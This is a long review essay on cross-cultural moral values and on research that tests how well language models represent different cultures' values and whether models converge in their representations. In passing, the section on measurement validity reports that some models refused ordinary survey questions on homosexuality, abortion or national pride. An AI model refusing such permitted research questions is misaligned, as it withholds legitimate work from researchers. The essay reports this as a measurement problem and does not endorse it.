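In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had a clear effect in four societies. These circumstances generally did not make the acts acceptable in any society. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings most, Fijian villagers on Yasawa Island least, and the Californians were in between. Some participants may have given the distant society's view instead of their own. Fessler and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because people often imagine that the past was more moral than the present, which would make a past wrong seem worse.

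Studies of dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others have used far larger samples. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online game in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. A 2018 paper reported about 40 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories. Players tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. Players were volunteers with internet access, and many were young, college-educated men, so the results are a poor guide to whole populations.

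Some of the same researchers then used three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses and found that, across countries, people were more willing to divert the trolley towards one person than to push someone in front of it. The strength of this preference varied considerably between countries, and people were less willing to sacrifice anyone in places where it is hard to find new friends and partners. Bago and colleagues ran similar dilemmas in 45 countries. In every cultural cluster, people objected more when sacrificing someone required physical force. In the United States and other Western countries, force mattered more when the harm was intended, but the evidence for this effect was inconclusive elsewhere.

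These dilemmas are better evidence about the structure of people's judgements than about their values in ordinary life, because few people ever have to choose whom a trolley hits, but nearly everyone has to decide how much to give a cousin and how much to give a stranger.

### Are countries moving apart?

Most of this evidence describes societies at one point in time. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) examines whether values are becoming more alike, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Jackson and Medvedev took the 40 questions that appeared in every round, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country.

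Disagreement between countries can be measured in two ways. *Value variation* is the standard deviation of the countries' averages on one question, so it shows how widely countries are spread. *Value distinctiveness* is the distance between one country's average and the median country's, so it shows which countries are unusual. Suppose three countries' averages for accepting divorce are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third average later rises to 0.7. Value variation rises from 0.10 to about 0.26. The third country's distinctiveness rises from 0.1 to 0.4, while that of the other two stays the same.

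Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The change was greatest for questions about tolerance and self-expression. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution and 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Support for tolerance and self-expression generally rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and changed little in Africa and Asia.

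The survey may have gradually added more unusual countries, which would make the world look more divided even if nobody's values had changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their values differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but not significantly more in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Divergence seems to have slowed, so it may be a stage in a longer process. If a new attitude spreads to some countries before others, their values will diverge and then converge as the rest catch up. The rest may not catch up, though, and attitudes to obedience in Pakistan and Australia moved in opposite directions.

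Wealth was the best predictor of which countries had similar values, but geography became more important. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.13 in the survey's third round to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have converged within regions while diverging across the world. The association alone doesn't establish this, because it could also rise if neighbours' values stayed as different as before while those of distant countries grew further apart.

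Any claim that the values of different countries have diverged assumes that those values can be placed on a common scale. Between 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Jackson and Medvedev point out that the gap grew by half, from 0.20 to 0.30. But each figure also rose by about half, so the two places changed almost equally relative to where they started. Saying that they diverged assumes that a step of 0.1 means the same amount of change anywhere on the scale.

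A survey that fails the tests of measurement invariance can even be wrong about whether two countries are converging or moving apart. Suppose acceptance of divorce really rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in one country and stays at 0.5 in another, so the gap closes. If people in the first country always give answers that are 0.3 too high, the survey will show a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 there, and the two countries will seem to have moved apart.

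### Galton's problem

The calculations about fair division and property treated each society as a separate piece of evidence. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies in the 1880s, Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. Societies may share a custom because they inherited it from the same ancestors or borrowed it from their neighbours. *Parasites and politics* explains that Galton worried such customs were duplicate copies of one original.

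Copying can produce misleading correlations. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example of Nobel prizes and IKEA stores, which tend to be found in the same countries because both are concentrated in northern Europe. Researchers also linked high rates of infectious disease to political conservatism, and some took this as evidence that disgust makes people conservative. According to *From Text to Thought*, the link is no longer statistically significant once researchers allow for shared language families and regions.

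Shared ancestry can make a search for counterexamples much less likely to find any. Suppose the 54 societies that approved of respecting property came from 18 families of three, and each family had inherited its attitude from a single ancestor. If one family in twenty disapproved, the chance that a sample of 18 families would include none of them would be about 40%, compared with 6% for 54 independent societies.

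Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that it doesn't remove it. Choosing societies that are far apart helps only partly. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that researchers have found significant similarities between related societies even in another well-known sample built for the same purpose. Statistical models that include language family trees or distances between countries can reduce the problem further. Jackson and Medvedev accounted for distance in one of their tests, and their main result held.

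Galton's problem matters less for whether a value is universal than for whether societies arrived at it independently. If every society had learned to respect property from one ancient people, the value would still be universal and a descriptive scale could include it, but nobody could say that sixty societies had each discovered it for themselves.

### Does agreement give a value authority?

Some people treat wide agreement on a value as a reason to follow it. In medical ethics, for example, writers often defend principles such as avoiding harm to patients by appealing to a "common morality". *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?* proposes using moral psychology to test whether people share this morality.

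But people also agree about things that few philosophers would defend. In every society Fessler and colleagues studied, people thought a distant wrong less bad than a nearby one. If universal agreement gave a judgement authority, a rape would matter less because it happened far away. Countries also agreed more about homosexuality in the 1980s, before acceptance had risen so much in the West. A normative scale based on what countries agreed about then would have been harsher towards gay people than one based on what they agree about now.

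Agreement between societies might still be evidence that a value is correct, just as agreement between witnesses can be evidence of what a car looked like. But the witnesses must not have copied one another, which is Galton's problem again, and they must have been likely to give a different description if the car had been different. Morality-as-cooperation makes it doubtful that moral agreement meets the second condition, because a useful belief can spread whether or not it is true, as in Sharon Street's example of caring for one's children. The philosopher Richard Joyce compares this to discovering that someone has slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. The discovery doesn't prove that he lost, but it leaves you without good reason to hold the belief until you find other evidence.

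Seeing cliffs helped our ancestors because the cliffs were really there, but the benefits of cooperation would explain why people value it even if there were no moral truths. This difference is a problem for the reply that evolution also gave people eyesight, which nobody distrusts for that reason.

This difference would disappear if being morally good meant promoting cooperation. Curry and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that moral judgements seem objective because "cooperation is an objective reality". Whether a rule helps people cooperate doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. If they are right, evolution would have given people at least roughly accurate moral beliefs, and the theory would support shared values instead of undermining them. But finding that people in 60 societies praise cooperation doesn't show that "good" means promoting it. That claim needs its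 own argument. Bloom asks why people regard cooperation as a duty instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream.

The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that people often favour moral rules that suit themselves. In an experiment they describe, two players shared their earnings after one had done three times as much work as the other. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer. Curry and colleagues reply that their theory predicts this, because it treats morals as strategies that serve the people who use them. This is a good defence of the theory as an explanation, but it makes the theory a weaker basis for authority, since other people have no obvious reason to accept a rule because it serves those who already follow it.

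Cooperation also leaves many choices open. Suppose two clans share a spring. If they fight over it, each gets a benefit of 1. If they take turns, each gets 5. If whoever arrives first may use it, the clan that lives nearer gets 7 and the other gets 3. Both clans do better under either rule than by fighting, and either rule could last for generations, because a clan that broke it would start a fight. So both clans have a good reason not to fight. But the total benefit is 10 under either rule, so they need a further standard, such as equality or the rights of whoever comes first, to choose between the rules.

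This is close to Wong's view that the purposes of morality rule out many moralities but leave more than one. It gives people a reason to follow some cooperative rule if they want the benefits of cooperation, and most people do. But that reason doesn't necessarily extend to outsiders. The two clans might share the spring and together keep a third clan away from it, and Curry and colleagues' list of ways to help one's group includes going to war to defend it.

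## How well do language models represent the values of different cultures?

Ethnographies and international surveys are slow and expensive, so some social scientists have suggested questioning language models instead of people. A model could represent a culture's values in at least three ways. Suppose a researcher wants to know about Moroccan attitudes to divorce:

- In a prediction task, the researcher asks the model how the average Moroccan would rate divorce.
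- In a role-play task, the researcher tells the model to answer as a Moroccan.
- In a default-answer task, the researcher asks in Arabic how justifiable divorce is, without mentioning Morocco.

A model can accurately predict the answers people in a culture would give without giving those answers itself, just as an anthropologist may predict Moroccans' answers accurately while disagreeing with them. A model that gives a liberal answer in Arabic may still predict that Moroccans would give a conservative one. It also isn't clear whose values a model's default answers in Arabic should match, since people speak Arabic from Morocco to Iraq.

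### Predicting a country's answers

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about the six moral foundations. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the researchers compared 103,680 such estimates with answers from 90,802 people, after adjusting the people's answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

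The models tended to overestimate moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and smaller for countries with a freer press. To get a single figure for each country, the researchers squared the errors on the six foundations, added them up and took the square root. A model that is off by half a point on every foundation gets √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22, almost the same as a model that is off by 1.2 on one foundation and right on the rest. The figure therefore measures the overall size of a model's error, but not which foundations it got wrong or in which direction.

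The GPT models had estimated other countries' answers in English, so the researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested the models on the seven kinds of cooperation in the theory of morality-as-cooperation, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists shouldn't replace human participants with models.

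That advice seems right, but "stereotyping" may not be the best description of the errors. A model could produce a similar pattern by giving different countries similar scores. Suppose the true average for care is 3.2 in a Western country and 4.2 in a non-Western one, and a model estimates 3.7 for both. It overestimates the Western country and underestimates the other by 0.5 each. This could explain part of the result if non-Western countries tend to score higher on the questionnaire, as Egypt did in the 19-country study of MFQ-2. It can't explain all of it, because the models also underestimated purity in most countries.

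A habit of agreeing with statements may also have raised some countries' survey averages. A model that was right about people's values but didn't account for this habit would count as wrong.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro. All of them are old as of late 2026, so current models' errors may differ in size. Wightman and colleagues gave questions about values to much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they asked for the models' own answers, so their results don't show whether prediction has improved.

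### Fourteen readers of the same story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used a role-play task that asked for the morals of stories instead of answers to a questionnaire. They point out that one reader of the fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, while another may conclude that people with plenty should share.

Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated them all into 14 languages. For each story in each language, they collected three morals from people living in the matching country, 588 in all. They gave the same summaries to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models, and told them to answer as a native speaker from that country. To compare two morals, they turned each into a representation and calculated how close the two were, with higher scores for more similar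 meanings.

When GPT-4o and Gemini stated the moral of a story, their answers were at least as similar to a person's answer as the answer of another person from the same country. But the models' answers varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages, and Gemini's did in 7.

The models' morals varied less than people's, but this is mainly a loss of human variety in general, and only a small part of it can be a loss of cultural variety. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 if they wrote in different languages, and only 0.011 more if they wrote in the same one (p = 0.054, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Most of the variety came from differences between individuals. Fourteen answers from one model are more like fourteen answers from one person than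 like answers from fourteen people, so one would expect them to vary less however much the model had learned about each country.

Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with Schwartz's ten basic values. The models' morals expressed already common values, such as security and benevolence, more often than people's morals did, and rarer values, such as power, achievement and hedonism, less often. GPT-4o and Gemini differed in how readily they applied the labels, but they agreed on 85.3% of them, and their labels put the values in much the same order of frequency.

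In more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, readers slightly preferred morals from their own country, but they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. A model could therefore please readers in every country while narrowing the range of lessons they come across.

Some participants seem to have used AI themselves. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's. Replacing them could exaggerate the gap between people and models, but the results went in the same direction when Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back.

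### Changing the language of the question

Changing the language of a question changes a model's answer. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 things are, including bribery, divorce and the death penalty, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the wording and languages of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers accordingly. For Nigeria, the weights were about 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

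The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but not in the way that people's answers vary between countries. The gap between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. As an invented example, if people in two countries rate divorce at 8 and 3, the model might give 7.5 and 6 in their languages, reducing the gap from 5 to 1.5. Most of the reduction came from homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language.

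The results differed on other topics. The model's answers condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost everywhere, and more strongly than people's answers do. Its answers on political violence varied more than those of people, nearly all of whom reject it. Distances within the WEIRD group and within the rest of the world also tended to grow slightly. If the model's answers did not depend on the language of the question, all of these distances would have shrunk.

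Using language to stand for country itself introduces some errors. Mexico, Peru and Argentina all held their surveys in Spanish, so this method gives them the same score even if their values differ. The same problem affects Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which share Arabic. A better model could not fix this unless researchers also named the country in the question.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 smaller models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models had to judge whether actions were permissible, and the researchers scored their judgements against people's, with 1 for a perfect match. One set of dilemmas, UniMoral, has answers from native speakers of each language, so a model can do well in Hindi only by agreeing with Hindi speakers. The average scores were:

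| Language | Agreement with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Models don't always match human judgements best when the question is in English, though. On dilemmas from China answered by Chinese annotators, the models scored highest when the dilemmas were translated into Russian (0.51), and slightly lower in English, Chinese and Spanish.

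Farid and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models rely more on shared abstractions than on local norms. It is at least as likely that the models have a poor command of some languages. Random guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5, so Western values alone can't easily explain a score of 0.32 in Hindi. The models may often have misunderstood the dilemmas or given answers that the researchers couldn't use.

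The models' explanations were more alike than their judgements. Farid and colleagues took explanations from the best-performing model, Qwen-3.5-27B, and had another model sort them by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties came first. Appeals to divine command were rare in every language, including Arabic. This is weak evidence about models in general, because the explanations came from one model and an expert checked only 40 of the labels, all in English or Hindi. A model's explanation also may not show how it reached its answer.

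The shared reasoning doesn't seem to come from copying the same English texts. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that matched its answers. Most matches whose web page they could identify were in the same language as the answer (97% for English answers, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish). Only about 3% of the text in the English answers matched training documents word for word. However, matching phrases don't show which documents shaped the model's moral judgements.

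### Four axes for Claude's values

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) looks at the values that Claude, the company's language model, expressed in real conversations where people asked, for example, whether to take a job or how to settle a quarrel with a friend. People ask chatbots for this kind of advice more often than they ask them to rate divorce from 1 to 10.

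The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's replies and combined those with similar meanings into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, divided equally among three versions of Claude and 20 languages. Claude itself labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

Next, the researchers used dimensionality reduction to produce four axes. This method replaces many measurements with a few that preserve as much of the variation as possible. For example, if replies that express warmth usually also express encouragement and seldom express rigour, one number running from warmth to rigour can replace all three labels. The researchers adjusted for differences in task, topic and the values users expressed, so that a warm user wouldn't make Claude look warm.

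| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that leaned furthest each way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance; doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour–execution | Intellectual honesty; getting results | Dutch; Indonesian |

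Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's expressed values. If the 339 labels were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes could capture only about 1.2% (4 ÷ 339). The axes are useful for spotting broad shifts, but they leave out the other 85% of the variation, so a language's position on them is far from a full description of the values Claude expresses in it. For example, two replies could have the same position on all four axes while one stressed privacy and the other thrift.

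The shifts are modest. Among the three versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If replies follow a bell curve, a random reply from Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one from Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the two models did not differ. Differences of this size could still matter to users. In Anthropic's example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

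It isn't clear what we can learn about culture from these differences. Polite phrases that count as warm in English may be ordinary good manners in Arabic, and Claude may have labelled them as warmth. Training data also varies between languages in quantity and kind, and Claude might be more formal in a language with a large share of professional writing. The researchers don't yet know which explanation is right, or how much of the variation is desirable. They also didn't compare Claude's values with those of the people who speak each language. The axes describe how Claude's replies differ from one another, and warmth and rigour are opposites on them only because Claude tends not to express both at once, though a good doctor may well do so.

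### Random variation and wording

Before asking which culture a model's answers resemble, one has to know whether the model would give the same answers again. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this with the ten survey questions behind one version of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*ₛₑₑd + *σ*ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ) / *σ*_culture.

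All three quantities are standard deviations. *σ*_seed measures how much the answers vary when the researcher repeats the same prompt ten times, and *σ*_prompt measures how much they vary across 30 versions of the instructions. These versions had a neutral, friendly or combative tone and described the respondent in slightly different terms, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". *σ*_culture measures how much the 12 models' average answers vary.

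The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question for which it could be calculated. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality differed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 alternative versions of the instructions.

Calling *σ*_culture the "cultural signal" is misleading, however, because it measures differences between models, not between cultures. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.4 between repeats and by 0.8 between versions of the prompt. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio of noise to *σ*_culture is (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6. If the other models become more alike and the standard deviation falls to 1, the ratio rises to 1.2, even though this model hasn't changed. A high ratio means that the question can't reliably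 distinguish this model from others. Testing whether the model is reliably closer to Sweden than to Egypt would require comparing the noise with the distance between those countries.

Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every version of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. Dropping these questions would be a poor solution because they are among those that separate countries most.

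In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to small changes in format, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

### Do human questionnaires work on models?

A model could give stable answers that have nothing to do with values, for example by agreeing with every statement. Psychologists often guard against careless agreement by including reversed statements in their questionnaires, such as "I care when others suffer" and "Other people's suffering is not my problem". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other.

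Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People's scores on the ordinary and reversed statements were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be. The models' scores were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed more with the ordinary statements also agreed more with their opposites. Response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the statement's content, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

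For example, suppose one model answers 5 to both statements about suffering and another answers 3 to both. A questionnaire with only the ordinary statement would give them care scores of 5 and 3. If it also includes the reversed statement, the researcher scores that answer backwards, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays 3. Both models then average 3, and the apparent difference in care disappears. Meyer and colleagues found that a standard measure of consistency was as high as 0.96 on questionnaires without reversed statements, but fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. The high consistency therefore reflected a steady tendency to agree with statements rather than a steady value.

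Didenko and colleagues also cite evidence on the other side from Rozen and colleagues, who found that models can reproduce Schwartz's circle of values under certain prompts. So some questionnaires may measure something in models under some conditions, but researchers have to show this even for questionnaires that work on people.

GYROval, a test by Didenko and colleagues, has models choose between actions instead of giving ratings. Each of its 224 short scenarios offers two reasonable courses of action. For example, a daughter might want to study abroad against her parents' wishes, with one option favouring her independence and the other her parents' authority. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall at the secular or emancipative end. Twenty models took the test in English, and 11 also took it in Russian.

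The scores depended heavily on the model's role. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57.3% when acting for the user. Didenko and colleagues therefore trusted the models' rankings more than their scores. The rankings agreed across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions. The ranks of models in the middle were much less stable, and T-lite's ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative dimension.

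Making models choose between options is only a partial remedy, because it avoids the tendency to agree with everything but a model may also tend to pick the second option. In the main test, the options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative one was second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a simple word-based check could identify it. A model that always picked the second option would score about 91% on those scenarios regardless of their content. If each scenario also appeared with its options swapped, that model would score 50%. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details are missing from the records. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test with the options swapped. No people have taken the test, so it can rank models but can't show whether any of them resembles Russians or Americans.

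### Which findings hold up

The finding that models lean broadly Western holds up best against these objections. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map when given neutral instructions, including Chinese-developed ones. Studies with other surveys, newer models and several languages also find models closer to Western populations. A particular model's coordinates, and any claim that it is closer to one country than to that country's neighbour, are much less reliable.

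Zewail and colleagues asked each question ten times and found the same pattern across models, languages and moral theories, so random sampling is an unlikely explanation. A general tendency to choose high or low numbers would shift the estimates for every country in the same direction, but the errors ran in opposite directions. A tendency to give similar numbers for every country could explain those errors. There is therefore stronger evidence that these models predicted non-Western answers badly than that they encoded a low opinion of non-Western morality.

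Vicario and colleagues' results come from one model and one wording in each language, so the position of any single country may be unreliable. The pattern across topics seems more reliable, because a single answering habit is unlikely to make a model condemn bribery everywhere, give answers close to Western ones on divorce, and give widely varying answers on political violence. Farid and colleagues' results show convincingly that the models matched native speakers less well in some languages, but not that different values were the cause.

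The story morals and Claude's conversations were free text, so rating scales can't have distorted them. The labels applied to that text could still be wrong. Anthropic's study has about 15,500 conversations per language, so random variation hardly matters, but if Claude mislabels Arabic courtesy as warmth, it will do so throughout the Arabic conversations. Having native speakers check a sample of the labels would do more to resolve this than collecting more conversations.

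### Country and class

All of these studies divide people by country or language. Wightman and colleagues asked whether other divisions matter as much. They took questions about values and opinions from the latest European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put each question 20 times, in English, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and used each model's most common answer.

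For each question, they divided the gap between a person's answer and a model's answer by the number of possible answers, then subtracted the result from 1 to get a match score. On a five-point question, answers of 2 and 4 score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. They then averaged the scores over the questions that every model had answered.

The models' answers were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians, with a difference of 0.09 in similarity. On five-point questions, that means Swedes' answers were on average a little less than half a step closer to the models'. Within the whole sample, the models were also closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. Similarity was 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and 0.039 higher for people who felt financially comfortable than for those who were struggling. Some of the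 religious gap may come from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, which the models mostly either refused to answer or answered in support of equal rights.

The differences between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social make-up. This suggests that Swedes did not score higher simply because Sweden has more graduates or fewer poor people. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, about as much as 15 social traits together. Country and those traits combined explained 28–43%. A model's answers may therefore fit a prosperous graduate in Sofia better than the Bulgarian average suggests, and an unemployed Swede worse than the Swedish average suggests.

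The scores are better for comparing groups than for comparing models. On a five-point question, a model that always answers 3 scores at least 0.6 against any person's answer, while a model that answers 5 can score as low as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. This may have raised its score even if it didn't share more of people's values.

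The results also depend on which questions are asked. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country explained much less of the variation on Schwartz's 21 portraits than on the full set of questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media as well as its people's values. A model could then look about equally close to Swedes and Bulgarians on questions about the importance of freedom or tradition, but much closer to Swedes on questions about what the government should do.

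## Do different AI models come to encode or hold the same values?

Language models from several companies mostly gave broadly Western answers when researchers questioned them about values. The models may encode moral concepts in similar ways or have similar preferences, but neither implies the other. A doctor and a poisoner may agree about which doses kill while wanting opposite things. Two models might both refuse to help with a theft even though one groups theft with cruelty and the other groups it with disobedience. Researchers study how models encode concepts mainly by comparing the patterns of numbers inside them, and study preferences by comparing the models' choices.

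### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and models that learn from either gradually come to represent that world.

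Each model uses its numbers in its own way, so researchers compare models by structure, as one might match two traditions' concepts, except that here they already know which items correspond. There are two usual measures:

- Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each item, lists the few items closest to it in each model, and calculates what share of them the two lists have in common.
- Whole-structure measures compare how close every item is to every other. A common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA.

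Two hypothetical models might both place mercy nearest to kindness, loyalty nearest to duty and purity nearest to cleanliness. Their nearest-neighbour overlap for these words would be perfect. But loyalty might be close to mercy in one model and far from it in the other, and only a measure of the whole structure would detect this difference.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they compared its ten nearest neighbours, the items a model represents most similarly to it. Better language models shared more of these neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. This is still well above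 chance, since two unrelated representations of the 1,024 items would overlap by about 0.01.

They suggest that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a good representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. They also assume in their mathematical argument that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. They concede that this fails for a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph can convey. The captions may also have made agreement too easy. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer scientist Alexei Efros points out that the pictures and captions were designed to contain very similar information.

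*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but calls the stronger claim, that they are converging on reality, unmotivated. The difference matters for values because texts about divorce depend partly on what their writers think of divorce. A model that perfectly recovered what lies behind those texts would represent who condemns divorce and how strongly, which would make it a very good descriptive scale. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, which would not remove those biases.

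### Neighbours and distances

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the measured similarity is spurious correlation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, worked out how much similarity chance alone could produce. They identified two ways a model's size can raise the score. First, when a model uses more numbers to represent each item, CKA rises even between unrelated representations. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so larger models, which tend to have more layers, have more chances of a good match by luck.

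To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. This gave them a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and two large ones score 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both corrected scores are 0.20, so the apparent convergence disappears.

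With real models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that they are converging on the whole structure. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

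In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and counts how many links two models' trees share. Agreement on this measure also rose with capability after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened at both the local and the global scale.

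How much the result weakened depended on how strict the test was. At the most tolerant setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other still counts for half. At the middle setting, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37. Few pairs of models would probably pass such a strict test, so the failure is better evidence against exact agreement than against rough agreement.

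*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) questions both results. A minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeats the local one. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these shared links increased with model size.

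Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. For the LLaMA-1 family of models, it turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

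Agreement about neighbours has the best support, but it depends on how many items researchers use. If they add items but still count only ten neighbours, the test becomes finer-grained. Among a thousand wrongs, the nearest neighbours of pickpocketing might be other kinds of theft, but among a million they might all be cases of pickpocketing, and the models would have to agree on which cases are most alike. Shi and colleagues think this at least partly explains why overlap collapses in larger tests.

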